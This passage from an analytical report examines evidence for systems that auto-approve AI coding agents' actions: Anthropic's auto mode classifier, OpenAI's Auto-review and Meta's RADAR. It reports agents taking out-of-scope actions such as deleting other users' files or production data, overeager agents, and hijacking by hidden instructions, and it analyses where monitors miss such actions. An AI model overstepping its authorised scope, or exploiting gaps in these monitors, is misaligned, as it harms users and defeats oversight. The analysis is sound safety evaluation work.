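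The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed. The samples are also small, and the exact confidence interval for Claude Code runs from 33% to 74%. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in the next.

The labels matter more than the sample size here. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that the benchmark's designers knew but that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, so the checkers did not know it. One such rule was that the agent may delete only the user's own files. Yang and colleagues then added the rules to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and needless blocks also became rarer. When the agents redid the tasks from the start with the rules stated,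 they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

So the high miss rates mostly reflect how poorly the agent and the checker do when both have to guess what the user meant. Real users also leave things out, but a benchmark built to be ambiguous doesn't measure how often, so the true miss rate in ordinary use could be well above 17% or fairly close to it.

### Comparing sessions that were already flagged

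In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. Besides the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic relied on real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

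That looks like a reduction of more than half. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Here is an invented example in which the pipeline always flags 63% of the harmful sessions:

| | All sessions | With serious harm | Flagged | Flagged, with serious harm | Harmful share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% |
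| Auto mode, equally safe | 100,000 | 100 | 2,625 | 63 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode, twice as harmful | 100,000 | 200 | 5,250 | 126 | 2.4% |

Both versions of auto mode reproduce Anthropic's result, although neither is safer than manual approval. They differ from manual approval in how many harmless sessions the denominator includes. The number could differ if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more steps that look suspicious, or if an attempt that the classifier blocks still triggers a flag.

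To put it generally, let $h$ be the share of sessions with serious harm, $a$ the share of those that the pipeline flags, and $F$ the share of all sessions that it flags. The harmful share of flagged sessions is $ah/F$, so

$$\frac{6.3\%}{2.4\%} \approx 2.6 = \frac{h_{\text{manual}}}{h_{\text{auto}}}\times\frac{a_{\text{manual}}}{a_{\text{auto}}}\times\frac{F_{\text{auto}}}{F_{\text{manual}}}$$

Users want to know the first ratio. Measuring the second would require checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. Anthropic could calculate the third from its own logs, but it hasn't published flag rates or even the number of sessions. The bias could also run the other way if the pipeline flags fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, in which case auto mode's real advantage is larger than 2.6.

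Even with a random sample of sessions, the two modes would be hard to compare because users pick their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems, so those who follow this advice will have more manual sessions in which serious harm is possible. Manual mode also doesn't guarantee that somebody reviewed the harmful command, since about half of users had a standing allow-rule for shell commands. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules, which may explain some of its advantage. That would be a real benefit, but not evidence that the classifier judges better than a person who sees a prompt.

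I expect the true effect to favour auto mode, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, but the 2.6 shouldn't be used as an estimate of that effect.

### The average user as the standard

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It wrote in the first report that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It argues that few people do this, and that many have already turned the prompts off.

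This seems right for a vendor that has to pick one default for everybody. Suppose 90% of users catch 10% of harmful actions and the other 10% catch 95%. Together they miss 81.5%. A classifier that misses 17% would be a large improvement overall, even though the miss rate for careful users would rise from 5% to 17%. The switch would do more harm than good in total only if each harmful action on a careful user's system did about 55 times as much damage as one elsewhere.

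The argument doesn't apply to the manager deciding about region B, because the company can measure what share of harmful actions its own reviewers catch and doesn't need to rely on the behaviour of an average Claude Code user. A classifier could well be better than reviewers who catch 40% of harmful actions, but it would probably be worse than reviewers who catch 95%.

Another piece of evidence in the August report is weaker than it looks. Gusto, a customer, reported that about 10% of its sessions contained a classifier denial, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the classifier was useful. But the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block. If sessions were about that long, Gusto would see the same figure even if every denial were a mistake.

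The second is a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded. If the attempts were all independent, this result would rule out a success rate above 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, they count as only 72 cases, and the limit is about 4%. Willison asked for more independent confirmation on this point.

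Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became available to all users in July. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations with a configuration for US health-privacy law. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first report and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with many additional rules. The 17% therefore describes a version that most people no longer use.

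### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex needs to act outside those limits, it asks for approval, and with Auto-review switched on, a second agent answers instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

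Auto-review's headline approval rate of 99.1% comes from requests in March 2026 that users had approved. The test left out requests that users had denied, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The 0.9% that Auto-review turned down could be harmless requests or dangerous ones that users had approved without enough scrutiny. Trębacz and colleagues present the figure as a measure of usability, and it can't be used to measure safety.

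The safety tests of Auto-review used existing and synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent was overeager and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. On a separate benchmark of harder cases, Auto-review objected to at least one action in 96.1% of the sessions.

Synthetic cases can be used to test whether a reviewer recognises dangers its designers already have in mind, and to compare two versions of the reviewer fairly. A low score on them is a clear warning, but a high score is harder to interpret because the designers choose the mix of cases. The overeager cases cover data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Suppose, for illustration, that Auto-review catches 98%, 95% and 78% of these, and that the test has equal numbers of each. The average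 is 90.3%, as in the published result. If 80% of the harmful actions in real use were irreversible operations and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the same reviewer would catch only 82%.

OpenAI's own figures vary with the mix of attacks tested. The 99.3% covers three categories of attack, and it drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are added. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some of the test's labels were wrong, and it is unclear what a perfect score would mean. Synthetic tests also leave out harms that nobody thought of, and they don't measure how often dangerous requests occur.

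None of these figures covers actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of all actions in the illustration. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, confirms that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but an agent can still ruin a day's uncommitted work within it.

It is also unclear how well Codex's reviewer uses its own ratings. Yang and colleagues found that, when the request stated the rules, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly cited small or reversible effects. A user might agree with that reasoning or might have wanted the rule followed.

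OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about the default. In its guide to permission modes, OpenAI still advises starting with human approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can use it.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta's RADAR system approves changes ("diffs") to the company's code. It is the only one of the three cases with recorded outcomes for many actions that ran without human review.

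A diff has to pass several checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting law. A model called the Diff Risk Score then predicts how likely the diff is to cause a production incident, and RADAR considers only diffs below a certain percentile of risk. The default cutoff is the safest 5% for most changes written by people, and often the safest 20% or 50% for AI-written changes. Finally, a language model reads the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every change is of a safe kind. Approved AI-written diffs wait before they are merged so that a person can object.

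Meta also uses a promotion rule. Many AI-written diffs come from *runbooks*, stored instructions for one type of change, such as removing unused code. To be promoted, a runbook must have gone 60 days with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and have produced a minimum number of accepted diffs. This rule is better than most of those described at the start of this report because it uses both outcomes and reviewers' verdicts. Meta also caps the number of diffs per runbook per day and permanently blocks specific runbooks that have caused incidents.

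Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, which means adding them to the code base. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at a third of the rate of other diffs, and production incidents were only a fiftieth as common. (The paper also says that the median time to close a diff fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long.)

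The safety comparison is mostly between easy diffs and hard ones. RADAR gets the diffs that a risk model has already picked out as safe, and those would have caused fewer incidents under human review as well. The paper's description of the risk score gives an idea of the size of this effect. As an example, it mentions flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is lower by a factor of

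$$\frac{0.6/0.1}{0.4/0.9} = 13.5$$

before anyone automates anything. RADAR's cutoffs are much stricter than this, and it has other filters too. A factor of 50 could therefore come entirely from selection. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random.

A smaller problem is that the denominator of the rates includes all the diffs RADAR reviewed, even the roughly 200,000 that it did not land. Some of these may have gone to human reviewers, and others may never have become part of the code. In the worst case, if all the incidents came from the diffs that RADAR landed, their incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs instead of 1/50.

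Meta also relaxed the risk cutoff from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that safety did not suffer. But it doesn't report separate incident rates for before and after the change, or for the newly admitted diffs. Even if those diffs caused several times as many incidents as the earlier ones, the overall rate could still be far below that of other diffs. The paper also doesn't give the approval rate before the change, so we can't tell how much automation Meta gained.

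Experts at Meta reviewed the production incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them, which is more informative than the ratios. If they were right, automation added no incidents, whatever the rate for other diffs. But they were judging in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. Their review also excludes harm that never became an incident, such as a small regression that somebody quietly fixed.

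Meta's results support automating changes of this kind at a company with good tests, gradual releases and an easy way to undo mistakes. They are much weaker evidence for automatically approving an agent's commands on live systems, where there may be nothing to revert. Even for code, the important comparison is between eligible diffs that RADAR landed and equally low-risk ones that people reviewed. Meta could make this comparison by sending a random few per cent of eligible diffs to human reviewers. At the paper's reported peak of 25,000 diffs a day, with about 60% approved, holding out 2% of the approved diffs would provide about 300 comparison cases a day.
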